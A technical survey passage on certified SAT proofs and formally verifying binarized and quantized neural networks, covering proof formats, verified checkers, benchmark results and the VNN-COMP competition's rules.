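Real-time checking takes the least time and disk space for large parallel runs. Götz and colleagues estimate that PalRUP adds two to three times as much time as ImpCheck on hard problems at large scales. ImpCheck also needs no disk space for proofs, while PalRUP writes about 5 GiB per second on 3,072 cores. A stored proof has little value to a company that verifies its software again after every change, because the next version will need a new proof.

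For a mathematical theorem, however, a real-time check can convince the people who ran it, but everyone else has to trust their report or solve the problem again. With a PalRUP proof, a sceptic can repeat the check without the solver. Checking the largest proofs is still a lot of work. The 127 seconds on 3,072 cores amount to about 108 hours on a single core, and the sceptic first has to obtain two terabytes of data.

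Stored proofs also help when someone later finds a mistake in the checking process. Philipp found defects in three checkers, and anyone who has kept a proof that one of them accepted can run a better checker on it. After a real-time check, the only way to recheck the result is to run the solver again, which may take a great deal of computation on hard problems. Szeider ran into this problem when he imported the hexagon theorem into Lean, because he had not stored the proofs.

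Schreiber points out that solvers could write their logs to disk while the checkers test them, which would give users both an immediate answer and a proof for later. The main obstacle is the size of the logs, since PalRUP keeps every lemma that every solver derives. On 768 cores, the median PalRUP proof was 33 GiB, while the median merged proof, which had been trimmed, was 1.2 GiB. Götz and colleagues plan to trim the fragments in parallel too. If trimming works as well on the fragments as it does on merged proofs, most parallel proofs would be small enough to store and share.

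## Certified verification of binarized networks, 2018–2025

A clausal proof can certify any result that can be expressed as an unsatisfiable formula. Such a formula is hard to write for most neural networks because they calculate with floating-point numbers, but binarized neural networks (BNNs) can be translated exactly into formulas. Each neuron in a BNN outputs a single bit, and each weight is +1 or −1. Developers use BNNs on phones and embedded devices, where memory and power are scarce.

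Verifying binarized networks also avoids a rounding problem. Exact verifiers usually model ordinary networks with exact real arithmetic, but the networks run with rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that this difference makes it possible to construct misclassified inputs for networks that a verifier has declared robust.

### A neuron as a counting constraint

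A neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs "true" if the sum isn't negative. Suppose the neuron x4 has the inputs x1, x2 and x3, the weights +1, −1 and +1, and the bias −1. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, x4 is true exactly when

x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0

Since −x2 equals ¬x2 − 1, this is the same as

x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 2 ↔ x4

So x4 is true exactly when at least two of the literals x1, ¬x2 and x3 are true. Every neuron can be written in this form, called a BNN constraint. Inputs with positive weights appear unchanged, inputs with negative weights appear negated, and the bias and the number of negative weights determine the threshold k.

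In practice, networks usually rescale the sum with several real-valued constants before they test its sign. The translation replaces these constants with a single whole-number threshold. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) work through a neuron with three inputs whose constants reduce to the condition that at least 1.065 inputs are true. The number of true inputs is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to 2 gives an equivalent condition. The last layer of a classifier, which picks the class with the highest score, also turns into counting constraints, one for each pair of scores compared.

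### Robustness as an unsatisfiable formula

An image classifier can recognise a picture correctly but fail on an adversarial input, a a version of the picture with changes too small for a person to notice. When the inputs are bits, the natural measure of a change is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ. A network is ε-robust for an input if it produces the same output for every input within Hamming distance ε of it.

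To verify this, a program combines three conditions in one formula:

- Every neuron satisfies its BNN constraint.
- At most ε input bits differ from the original input.
- The output differs from the original output.

A solution to the formula is an adversarial input within the allowed distance. An unsatisfiable formula guarantees that no such input exists. The distance limit is itself a counting constraint, because it requires at least n − ε of the n input bits to keep their values.

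Baluta and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, five hidden neurons and one output:

| Neuron | True exactly when |
|---|---|
| v1 | at least two of x1, x2, x3 are true |
| v2 | at least one of x1, ¬x2, x3 is true |
| v3 | at least one of ¬x1, x2, x3 is true |
| v4 | at least one of x1, x2, ¬x3 is true |
| v5 | at least one of ¬x1, ¬x2, x3 is true |
| y | all five of v1 to v5 are true |

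When all three inputs are false, v1 and y are false. Changing any one input leaves v1 false, so the network is 1-robust for the all-false input, and the formula for ε = 1 is unsatisfiable. The network is not 2-robust, because making x3 and either x1 or x2 true makes y true. The formula for ε = 2 therefore has two solutions.

### Translating neurons into clauses

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017, published in conference proceedings in 2018), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues translated whole networks into clauses. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues independently did the same, using a logic circuit as an intermediate step.

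Counting a neuron's true inputs is awkward to express in clauses. The neuron x4 needs only six. Three of them (`-1 2 4`, `-1 -3 4` and `2 -3 4`) make x4 true whenever two of its input literals are true, and the other three make it false whenever two are false. But a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses of this kind, one for every set of 50 inputs that could make it true and one for every set of 51 that could make it false.

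Narodytska and colleagues therefore used a sequential counter, an existing encoding that introduces new variables for partial counts. The variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if the first i − 1 literals already include j true ones, or if they include j − 1 and the next literal is true as well:

r(i, j) ↔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

The last of these variables, r(n, k), has the same value as the neuron's output. For x4, two partial counts remain after simplification. The new variable x5 is true if at least one of x1 and ¬x2 is true, and x6 is true if both are:

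| Definition | Clauses |
|---|---|
| x5 ↔ x1 ∨ ¬x2 | `-5 1 -2`, `5 -1`, `5 2` |
| x6 ↔ x1 ∧ ¬x2 | `-6 1`, `-6 -2`, `6 -1 2` |
| x4 ↔ x6 ∨ (x3 ∧ x5) | `-4 6 3`, `-4 6 5`, `4 -6`, `4 -3 -5` |

The counter needs ten clauses here instead of six, but its size grows only in proportion to n times k. For the neuron with 100 inputs, it needs about 5,000 new variables and 20,000 clauses.

This route produces an ordinary CNF formula, so certification requires no new tools. Any solver that writes DRAT or LRAT proofs can refute the formula, and existing checkers can confirm the proof.

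The drawback is size. Narodytska and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 200 neurons and three of 100. Their formulas had on average 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 12 million clauses. They used 200 images from each of three datasets and gave the solver Glucose 300 seconds per image. Here ε was the largest change allowed in the brightness of any pixel. These are the results for the digits with photographs in the background:

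| Largest change per pixel | Images settled | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 138 |
| 3 | 107 | 20 |
| 5 | 104 | 3 |

They also tried solving the formula in two parts. The solver first looks for a permitted change to the image and the resulting outputs of the first layer. It then checks whether the rest of the network can misclassify the image given those outputs. If it can't, an unsatisfiable core shows which outputs were responsible, and a new clause rules out that combination. This method was faster on average than the direct method and settled 116 images instead of 104 in the last row, but it settled slightly fewer of the plain digits.

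Narodytska and colleagues call the robust images "certifiably" robust because the solver, Glucose, searches completely, unlike an attack that fails to find an adversarial input. They don't describe any proof checking, so a reader still has to trust that Glucose's answer is correct.

### Propagating neurons directly

Jia and Rinard did without the counter clauses. Their solver MiniSatCS, an extension of MiniSat, stores each neuron as a single constraint and keeps track of how many of its literals are true and how many are false. Four rules then replace unit propagation through thousands of clauses. For a neuron with n literals and threshold k, they are:

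| Known values | Conclusion | Example with x4 |
|---|---|---|
| k literals are true | the output is true | x1 and x3 true: x4 is true |
| n − k + 1 literals are false | the output is false | x1 and x3 false: x4 is false |
| the output is true and n − k literals are false | the other literals are true | x4 true, x1 false: x2 is false and x3 is true |
| the output is false and k − 1 literals are true | the other literals are false | x4 false, x3 true: x1 is false and x2 is true |

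If a conclusion contradicts a value already assigned, the solver has a conflict and learns a clause from it as usual.

Jia and Rinard compared MiniSatCS with three other solvers on a convolutional network for digits, using 40 test images. MiniSatCS took 0.7 seconds on average. MiniSat took 226 seconds with counter clauses, the SMT solver z3 took 147, and RoundingSat took 34. RoundingSat works with linear inequalities, two of which can express a neuron without any new variables. For x4, they are:

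x1 + ¬x2 + x3 + 2·¬x4 ≥ 2

¬x1 + x2 + ¬x3 + 2·x4 ≥ 2

If x4 is true, the first inequality requires two true literals and the second holds automatically. If x4 is false, it is the other way round.

Training affected verification time even more than the choice of solver did. When Jia and Rinard trained a large digit-recognition network with a penalty for high thresholds, the average threshold fell from 148 to 2.7. MiniSatCS hit its one-hour limit on 65 percent of the test images without the penalty, but took five milliseconds on average with it. The penalty reduced accuracy on unmodified digits from 98.9 to 96.3 percent, which may be acceptable, but on small colour photographs it reduced accuracy from 54 to 35 percent.

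This large digit network has about 48,000 neurons, counting every position in its convolutional layers, so direct propagation scales beyond the few hundred neurons that Narodytska and colleagues tested. But it leaves the result without a certificate, because a DRAT or LRAT checker works only with clauses, and MiniSatCS's input has no clauses for the neurons. When the solver learns a clause from a neuron, the checker has nothing to propagate with and rejects the clause. In principle, a solver could log its learned clauses as a proof for the counter encoding, because unit propagation on the counter clauses leads to the same conclusions. The checker would then have to process the millions of clauses that the solver avoids.

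### A proof step for neurons

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof format instead. Its solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, adds the four rules to CryptoMiniSat, which already handles parity constraints. It also learns shorter clauses than MiniSatCS does, and shorter clauses rule out more assignments. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 3 has five true literals although its output is false. Any three of them are enough to cause the conflict, so CryptoMiniSat-BNN puts only three in the clause, while MiniSatCS includes all five.

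Yang and colleagues illustrate the format with a small unsatisfiable input:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `p cnf 4 5` | header, for four variables and five constraints |
| `1 -2 0` | clause 1: x1 or not x2 |
| `-1 3 0` | clause 2: not x1 or x3 |
| `x 1 -2 -3 0` | parity constraint on x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 |
| `-4 0` | clause 3: x4 is false |
| `b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0` | the neuron x4 from above: its three literals, a 0, the threshold 2 and the output 4 |

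The solver begins by guessing that x3 is true. Since x4 is false, at most one of the neuron's literals can be true, so x1 must be false and x2 must be true. This contradicts clause 1. To explain the conflict to a clausal checker, the solver writes down what it concluded from the neuron as two clauses, `-1 -3` and `2 -3`. In the checker's format, the letters `i cb` mark a clause that follows from a BNN constraint. In the first such line, the new clause is number 4, `-1 -3`. The `1` after the first 0 is the number of the BNN constraint, and `u 3` names clause 3, which fixes x4 as false. The letters `i cx` do the same for a parity constraint. All the other clauses are RUP steps with hints, as in LRAT. The proof starts with a line that repeats the parity constraint. Without the deletion lines, the rest is:

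| Proof line | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| `i cb 4 -1 -3 0 1 u 3 0` | x1 and x3 are true | two of the neuron's literals are true, but clause 3 makes x4 false |
| `i cb 5 2 -3 0 1 u 3 0` | x2 is false, x3 is true | two of the neuron's literals are true, but clause 3 makes x4 false |
| `6 -3 0 4 1 5 0` | x3 is true | clause 4 makes x1 false, clause 1 makes x2 false, clause 5 is false |
| `7 -1 0 6 2 0` | x1 is true | clause 6 makes x3 false, clause 2 is false |
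| `8 -2 0 7 1 0` | x2 is true | clause 7 makes x1 false, clause 1 is false |
| `i cx 9 1 2 3 0 1 0` | x1, x2 and x3 are false | two of the parity constraint's literals are true, which is an even number |
| `10 0 7 6 9 8 0` | none | clauses 7 and 6 make x1 and x3 false, clause 9 makes x2 true, clause 8 is false |

Clauses 4 and 5 are two of the six clauses that describe x4 directly, with the literal `4` removed because it is false here. The new proof step can therefore produce any clause from the direct encoding when the proof needs it. For the neuron with 100 inputs, the proof contains only the clauses that the solver used, so the full set of 2 × 10²⁹ never has to be written out.

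### From the solver to the verified checker

Three programs produce and check such a proof:

1. **CryptoMiniSat-BNN** writes the proof in FRAT-XOR-BNN, which adds steps for neurons to FRAT-XOR. During the search, it only remembers which neuron forced which value. It writes the corresponding clause later, if it needs the clause to analyse a conflict.
2. **FRAT-xor-bnn**, the elaborator, finds missing hints for the ordinary lemmas and writes the result in XLRUP, the format shown above. It does not check the steps for neurons, but passes them on.
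3. **cake_xlrup-BNN**, an extension of cake_xlrup, checks everything. Like cake_lpr, it is verified down to its machine code.

To check a clause from a neuron, cake_xlrup-BNN assumes all the clause's literals are false, sets the values given by the listed unit clauses, and looks for a contradiction by counting. It stores each neuron's literals as a row of bits. A neuron's inputs usually have consecutive variable numbers, so the checker reserves bits only for that range.

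The developers had to restrict CryptoMiniSat in two ways. The solver normally replaces a variable with an equivalent one wherever it occurs, but they disabled this inside neurons because it would require a proof step that combines the neuron with other constraints, and the format has no such step. They also switched off propagation through neurons and parity constraints during one clause-shortening technique, because the proofs for that technique are purely clausal.

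The correctness theorem covers the file of clauses and constraints, but users still have to trust the program that writes this file from the trained network. That program is simpler than one that generates counter clauses, since each neuron takes only one line of the file.

Certification also exposed an error in the solver. When a neuron's output is false, fewer than k of its n literals are true, so at least n − k + 1 are false. CryptoMiniSat-BNN handles this case by negating all the literals, which lets it keep using "at least" constraints. But the code didn't negate the literals in its list of literals to watch for changes. The solver's counts could then be wrong, and it made incorrect deductions from some neurons. Yang and colleagues found the error when they ran benchmark problems through the whole chain, and report that conventional testing would not have found it easily.

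### Results on robustness queries

Yang and colleagues tested the chain on 960 robustness queries that Baluta and colleagues had created for networks of various sizes. An adversarial input exists for 835 of them. For the other 125, the formula is unsatisfiable and the answer needs a proof. Each program had 500 seconds and 16 GB of memory:

| Solver and checker | Form of the neurons | Refuted | Certified |
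|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL and cake_lpr | clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat and VeriPB | inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN and cake_xlrup-BNN | BNN constraints | 125 | 124 |

The first two combinations failed for different reasons. With clauses, the solver was the bottleneck, since cake_lpr confirmed every proof that CaDiCaL produced. With inequalities, the solver was nearly as successful as CryptoMiniSat-BNN, but VeriPB ran out of time on almost half of the proofs. VeriPB's results are also not fully verified, because Yang and colleagues did not run its verified backend, which would have taken more time. They used the 2023 version of VeriPB because the 2024 version was slightly slower on these problems.

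On the queries that both combinations certified, the new chain was 9 times as fast as CaDiCaL with cake_lpr and 18 times as fast as RoundingSat with VeriPB. The new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS when neither wrote a proof. Keeping the neurons intact therefore helps both the solver and the checker, and users can get a certificate without giving up speed.

### Counting adversarial inputs

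The answer to most of these queries was that an adversarial input exists. This is not very informative, because training is a statistical process and one would expect almost any network to have a few. Knowing how many there are is more useful. In the three-input network, two of the seven inputs within Hamming distance 2 of the all-false input are adversarial.

Counting can also reveal tampering. Suppose an attacker wants the small network to output "false" whenever x3 is true. The original network does this for only one input with x3 true. If the attacker changes v1 so that it no longer depends on x2 and is true only when x1 and x3 are both true, the network does it for two. Baluta and colleagues use such counts to measure how far such an attack has succeeded, and to estimate how often a network's prediction depends on a sensitive attribute such as gender.

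Baluta and colleagues used approximate model counting, the method behind ApproxMC, to estimate how many inputs are adversarial, because random testing needs far too many samples for a sound estimate when such inputs are very rare. Random testing is simpler and works if adversarial inputs are common, but rare failures are often the ones that matter for security.

Counting solutions requires a more careful translation into clauses than answering a yes-or-no query. Many encodings guarantee only that the new formula has a solution if the original has one. The variables they add may then take several values for the same input, so the counter would count that input more than once. Baluta and colleagues solved this by counting only distinct assignments to the original variables, and proved that their encoding preserves this number.

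Yang and colleagues extended the certified version of ApproxMC to BNN constraints. The existing Isabelle proof of its accuracy guarantee was general enough that they mainly had to add a formal definition of formulas with such constraints. They gave each program 5,000 seconds and ran all 960 queries:

| Form of the neurons | Counted, with certificate | Certificate checked |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 663 | 41 |
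| BNN constraints | 832 | 827 |

Nearly all the certificates for the clausal version failed because of the extra variables in the counter clauses. Each solution in a certificate gives the value of every variable, so listing 73 solutions to a formula with a million variables takes 73 million entries. BNN constraints need no extra variables, so the lists are short. On the queries that both versions certified, the new version was 218 times as fast.

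The new version is competitive even with counters that produce no certificates. With 4 GB of memory, the ordinary ApproxMC finished 770 queries and a version based on inequalities finished 816. The exact counter Ganak finished 424.

### How far this scales

These networks are small. Yang and colleagues describe earlier SAT-based methods as limited to "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers, which is a little unfair to Jia and Rinard's convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other tools handle much larger networks, including ones that are not binarized. Many of those tools use bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer, and checks whether the final ranges rule out a wrong answer.

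The larger tools are less trustworthy, though. Verifiers entered in the annual neural network verification competition have repeatedly given incorrect results, and Yang and colleagues knew of no fully verified proof checker for such tools in 2025. Users therefore have to choose between a strong guarantee for a small binarized network and a weaker one for a network of practical size.

The experiments don't show the limits of the certified approach. Without proofs, CryptoMiniSat-BNN decided each of the 960 queries within 75 seconds, so this benchmark is no longer hard for it. Yang and colleagues did not try the certified chain on networks as large as Jia and Rinard's, although they hope to extend it to binarized vision and language models. Jia and Rinard's results suggest that success would depend heavily on training the networks with verification in mind, which can greatly reduce accuracy.

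Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a binarized network has an input that produces a given output. A neuron with threshold 1 acts as an "or" of its literals, and a neuron whose threshold equals its number of literals acts as an "and", so a network can represent any CNF formula. Any adversarial input is a short certificate that a network isn't robust. But some robust networks have no short certificate of robustness in any format, unless every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof in some proof system, which most researchers doubt.

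Restricting how an attacker may change an image can make verification much easier. If the attacker may cover a rectangle of the image with arbitrary pixels, deciding whether this can change the result is still NP-complete. Goyal and Dutta show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the patch must be a single colour. As the colour value rises, each neuron in the first layer changes its output at most once. For each patch position, a program therefore has to test only n + 1 colours, where n is the number of neurons in that layer, and can do so without a SAT solver.

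Other work from 2026 looks for faster ways to search. In *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026) turn robustness queries into problems of minimising a quadratic function of bits, which suit quantum-inspired solvers and hardware called Ising machines. They tried this on black-and-white images of digits with simulated annealing and a related method. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) applies Ising hardware to the same task. If simulated annealing finds an adversarial input, anyone can check it by running the network. If it finds none, it may have missed one, so a guarantee of robustness still needs a complete search and a proof.

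## Quantized networks: how far clausal proofs reach, 2020–2026

Binarized networks are uncommon in practice. Quantized networks, which use a few bits per number instead of one, are much more common. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot computer to run 8-bit networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) mention in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

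A quantized neuron computes only with integers. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products and a bias in a wider register, the accumulator. It then divides the sum by a power of two and rounds down, which hardware does by dropping the lowest bits. Finally, it clamps the result, replacing values below the output's range with the minimum and values above it with the maximum.

With k-bit numbers and n inputs, an accumulator of 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits can't overflow. An 8-bit neuron with a 784-pixel image as input needs a 27-bit accumulator, and most hardware provides 32 bits.

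The following neuron has two 4-bit inputs, a and b, with weights 3 and −2:

y = min(15, max(0, ⌊(3a − 2b) / 2⌋))

For a = 5 and b = 3, the sum is 9 and the output is 4. For a = 15 and b = 0, the rounded value is 22, which the neuron clamps to 15. There are only 256 possible inputs, and every step is an operation on bits, so a CNF formula can describe the neuron exactly.

### When rounding changes the verdict

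If a and b are both 1, this neuron outputs 0, but the same neuron without rounding outputs 0.5. A large weight in the next layer can amplify that difference enough to change the classification. A proof about the real-valued network therefore doesn't carry over to its quantized version.

More bits don't necessarily help. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), constructed a tiny network that is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. They also trained a digit classifier with 890 neurons and compared the real-valued network with its quantized versions on 244 images:

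| Bits | Only the real-valued network is robust | Only the quantized network is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 6-bit figure looks worse than it is because that network misclassified about 27 percent of the images even without an attack, and the comparison seems to count those images as not robust. The 8-bit network was only slightly less accurate than the real-valued one, but the two verdicts still differed on about one image in 30.

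Quantization affected other properties too. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100 and calculated how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The maximum change was 15 points when the network was quantized to 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average error was about the same.

### Networks as bit-vector formulas

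Giacobbe and colleagues got these exact answers by writing the network as a formula over bit-vectors, fixed-width rows of bits that behave like processor integers. As with binarized networks, any solution to the formula is an attack. They gave the formula to Boolector, an SMT solver that specialises in bit-vectors.

The order of the additions greatly affected solving time. Hardware adds the products to the accumulator one at a time. When the formula used the same order, Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and exceeded the 16-hour limit on all the larger versions. Repeatedly splitting each sum in half gives the same total, because integer addition doesn't depend on the order. This reduced the median to 18 minutes at 6 bits and let Boolector handle 10 bits in about nine hours. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

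Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas easier to solve. They first calculated a range of possible values for each neuron. If the range showed that a neuron could never reach one of its limits, they left out that part of the clamping. They also used no more bits than the range required, and reused multiplications where possible, since 6x is just 3x shifted by one bit. They tested this on a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes, using Boolector with CaDiCaL as its SAT solver:

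| Largest change per pixel | Images tested | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

Most of the improvement came from simplifying the clamping. Without that step, the total fell from 318 images to 88, while using the full bit widths lowered it by only three.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024), which used Boolector's successor, Bitwuzla, also needed this kind of tuning. Negative numbers slowed the solver considerably, so the encoding multiplies only non-negative numbers and combines the negative terms into a single subtraction.

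Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For real-valued networks with ReLU neurons, the corresponding problem is NP-complete, which most researchers believe is easier. The proof encodes formulas with "for all" and "there exists" in neurons wide enough for one output to hold an entire truth table. The input file stays short because it gives a neuron's width as an ordinary number, even when that width is 2^k bits.

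Henzinger and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why tools for quantized networks lag, but it has little bearing on 8-bit networks. When the bit widths are small and fixed, a program can check a proposed attack in polynomial time by running the network, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. The practical difficulty comes more from the size of the formulas.

### One neuron in clauses

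Bit-blasting turns bit-vector arithmetic into clauses, one column of bits at a time. A full adder adds three bits and produces a sum bit and a carry bit. The sum takes eight clauses and the carry six. A half adder adds two bits and takes seven clauses in total. Each adder introduces two new variables.

For the neuron above, the translation works as follows:

| Step | Method | New variables | Clauses |
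|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | four bits each for a and b | 8 | 0 |
| 3a | add a and 2a with two full and two half adders | 8 | 42 |
| 3a − 2b | three full adders and two the size of half adders | 10 | 56 |
| Rounding | drop the lowest bit | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping | four clauses for each output bit | 4 | 16 |
| Total | | 30 | 114 |

Doubling a number moves its bits one place left, so it needs no clauses. Clamping makes an output bit true exactly when the rounded value isn't negative and either the corresponding bit or the bit worth 16 is true.

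An 8-bit layer needs a far larger encoding. Multiplying by a weight with four bits equal to 1 takes three additions of at least 8 bits each, and adding the product to the accumulator takes another of at least 16 bits. Together, these additions need about 40 full adders, with 80 variables and 560 clauses. A network that is tiny by current standards might have a first layer with 784 inputs and 64 neurons. At that rate, the layer's 50,176 weights need roughly 4 million variables and 28 million clauses before any simplification.

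### Assembling a certificate

Verifying a property of the small neuron involves adding the property's negation to the formula. For example, y should be 0 whenever a is at most 5 and b is at least 8, because 3a is then at most 15 and 2b at least 16. Two clauses limit a, one limits b, and a fourth requires some output bit to be true. The resulting formula has 118 clauses and is unsatisfiable.

A certificate for a whole network would work the same way:

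1. A program writes the network and the negated property as a bit-vector formula.
2. A verified bit-blaster translates it into CNF. Its theorem guarantees that if the bit-vector formula has a solution, so does the CNF formula.
3. A SAT solver refutes the CNF formula and writes an LRAT proof.
4. A verified checker confirms the proof.

Verified tools already exist for the last three steps, except for the solver, which nobody needs to trust. Lean's `bv_decide` command proves statements about bit-vectors this way. Philipp points out that the command relies partly on Lean's compiler, so Lean's small kernel doesn't check everything.

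Philipp's agents built a similar chain in Isabelle. A single theorem covers the path from the bit-vector formula to the LRAT check and shows that the CNF formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the original is. The chain supports multiplication, shifts and signed arithmetic, the main operations in a quantized neuron. It certified 80 of 81 test queries, and the remaining one was satisfiable.

An LRAT proof does not guarantee a correct answer if the solver misreads its input, as Sundance's error showed. Philipp also found that Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 mishandled certain local definitions and reported "unsatisfiable" for a formula with a solution. Nothing suggests that this affected the network experiments.

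The Isabelle chain has its own weak point, an unverified parser with no second implementation to compare it with. A reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors into the parser, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of them. One of the missed errors confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", which in a classifier could turn a tie into a win. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

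Nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for a network with more than one bit per neuron. Henzinger and colleagues used CaDiCaL, which can now write LRAT, but they report no proofs. The main uncertainty is scale, since Philipp's 81 queries came from program verification and a bit-blaster that handles those may struggle with 28 million clauses. Solving has improved since 2020. In July 2026, a combination of Bitwuzla and the parallel solver Mallob won the SMT competition's parallel track for bit-vectors "by a wide margin", according to its developers, SAtRes.

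**Integer programming** avoids bit-blasting. *QVIP* (2022) uses it to verify quantized networks. In the example, the rounded value v satisfies

2v ≤ 3a − 2b ≤ 2v + 1

These two inequalities replace the 98 clauses for the additions. A typical solver for such problems lets variables take fractional values to get bounds, then splits the problem into cases. It produces no clausal proof because it never derives clauses from a CNF formula. In principle, it could justify its steps in VeriPB, with each integer written as a weighted sum of bits. But it usually calculates with rounded floating-point numbers, so someone would have to reconstruct exact steps from them.

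### Does the formula describe the right network?

Even a complete certificate would apply only to the formula that the first program wrote, and that formula may not match the intended definition. In Giacobbe and colleagues' paper, for example, the definition rounds towards zero, but the formula uses an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down, so the two can differ for negative numbers. If the sum is −3, the shift is one bit, and a bias of 2 is added after rounding, the definition gives 1 and the formula gives 0. Giacobbe and colleagues say that the hardware also shifts, so the formula is probably right and the definition wrong. A proof checker would accept a valid refutation of a formula that encodes either kind of rounding.

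One remedy is to define the network's arithmetic in a proof assistant and prove that the translation follows it. Someone would still have to check that the definition matches the software on the device, for instance by comparing their outputs on many inputs.

People sometimes change a network to make verification possible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes several cases. One database index uses a tree of networks, which verifiers can't easily handle, so the benchmark's developers trained a single larger network instead. Another benchmark needed a property relating outputs to inputs, which the competition's query format, VNN-LIB, couldn't express, so the benchmark's developers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. The second change is harmless if done correctly, but in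 the first case the verified network is not the one in the original application.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) aim to give the query format rigorous foundations in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. A precise meaning for each query would make it possible to prove a translation correct, but the query could still specify the wrong property. For example, robustness around one image doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a different photograph of the same object.

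### A competition without compulsory proofs

In the 2025 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. A tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers ran through the network, but a tool could report that a property held without supplying evidence. If tools disagreed, the organisers accepted the violation only if its counterexample worked. On most benchmarks, then, a wrong claim that a property held went unnoticed unless a competitor found a counterexample, much as in the SAT competition of 2009.

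Some benchmarks catch such errors by using problems with known answers. One converts 100 random CNF formulas, half of them unsatisfiable, into networks. But these tests can't confirm a tool's answers on other problems.

Kaulen and colleagues counted results in the regular track in two ways, because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. The strict count required an exact violation on the organisers' machine, while the other allowed an error of one millionth:

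| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples (strict) | "Holds" answers credited (strict) | "Holds" answers credited (with tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 2 | 926 | 908 |
| nnenum | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| NNV | 0 | 747 | 728 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 1,122 | 740 |

SobolBox is a special case because it samples inputs and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. The last two columns show that, with the tolerance, five of the seven tools lost credit for some "holds" answers, presumably because the organisers accepted counterexamples that had narrowly failed before. The zeros in the first column are therefore weak evidence that a tool is correct.

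Kaulen and colleagues name proofs for these answers as a longer-term goal. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) announced procedures similar to those of previous years. On the competition's website, the organizers ask tool developers for scripts to install and run their programs. Neither the website nor the call mentions a proof requirement. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's goal as comparing the tools' scalability and speed.

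### Could VNN-COMP require proofs?

The SAT Competition's experience is an argument for such a rule, but network verifiers face some obstacles that SAT solvers did not.

Ordinary clausal proofs can't handle real arithmetic, but other kinds of proof can. The verifier Marabou splits a problem into cases, for instance by whether a neuron is active, until the linear constraints in each case contradict each other. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes Marabou's proofs as trees of these cases, with a list of multipliers at each leaf. The checker only has to multiply the leaf's constraints by these numbers and add the results. If a leaf contains x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, the multipliers 1, 1 and 1 are enough, because adding the last two constraints gives x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the first.

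These proofs can become very large, because the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. The proof checker also needs to be verified. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is part of Marabou itself, and a checker would be easier to verify if it were written in a functional programming language. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) had already started work on such a checker.

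GPU methods are a harder problem. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are converging on bound propagation on GPUs, combined with case splitting. These tools calculate with rounded numbers and may go through a huge number of cases. A proof would need bounds that hold in exact arithmetic, and checking them all could take much longer than the original run. A strict proof requirement introduced now might exclude the tools that solve the most problems.

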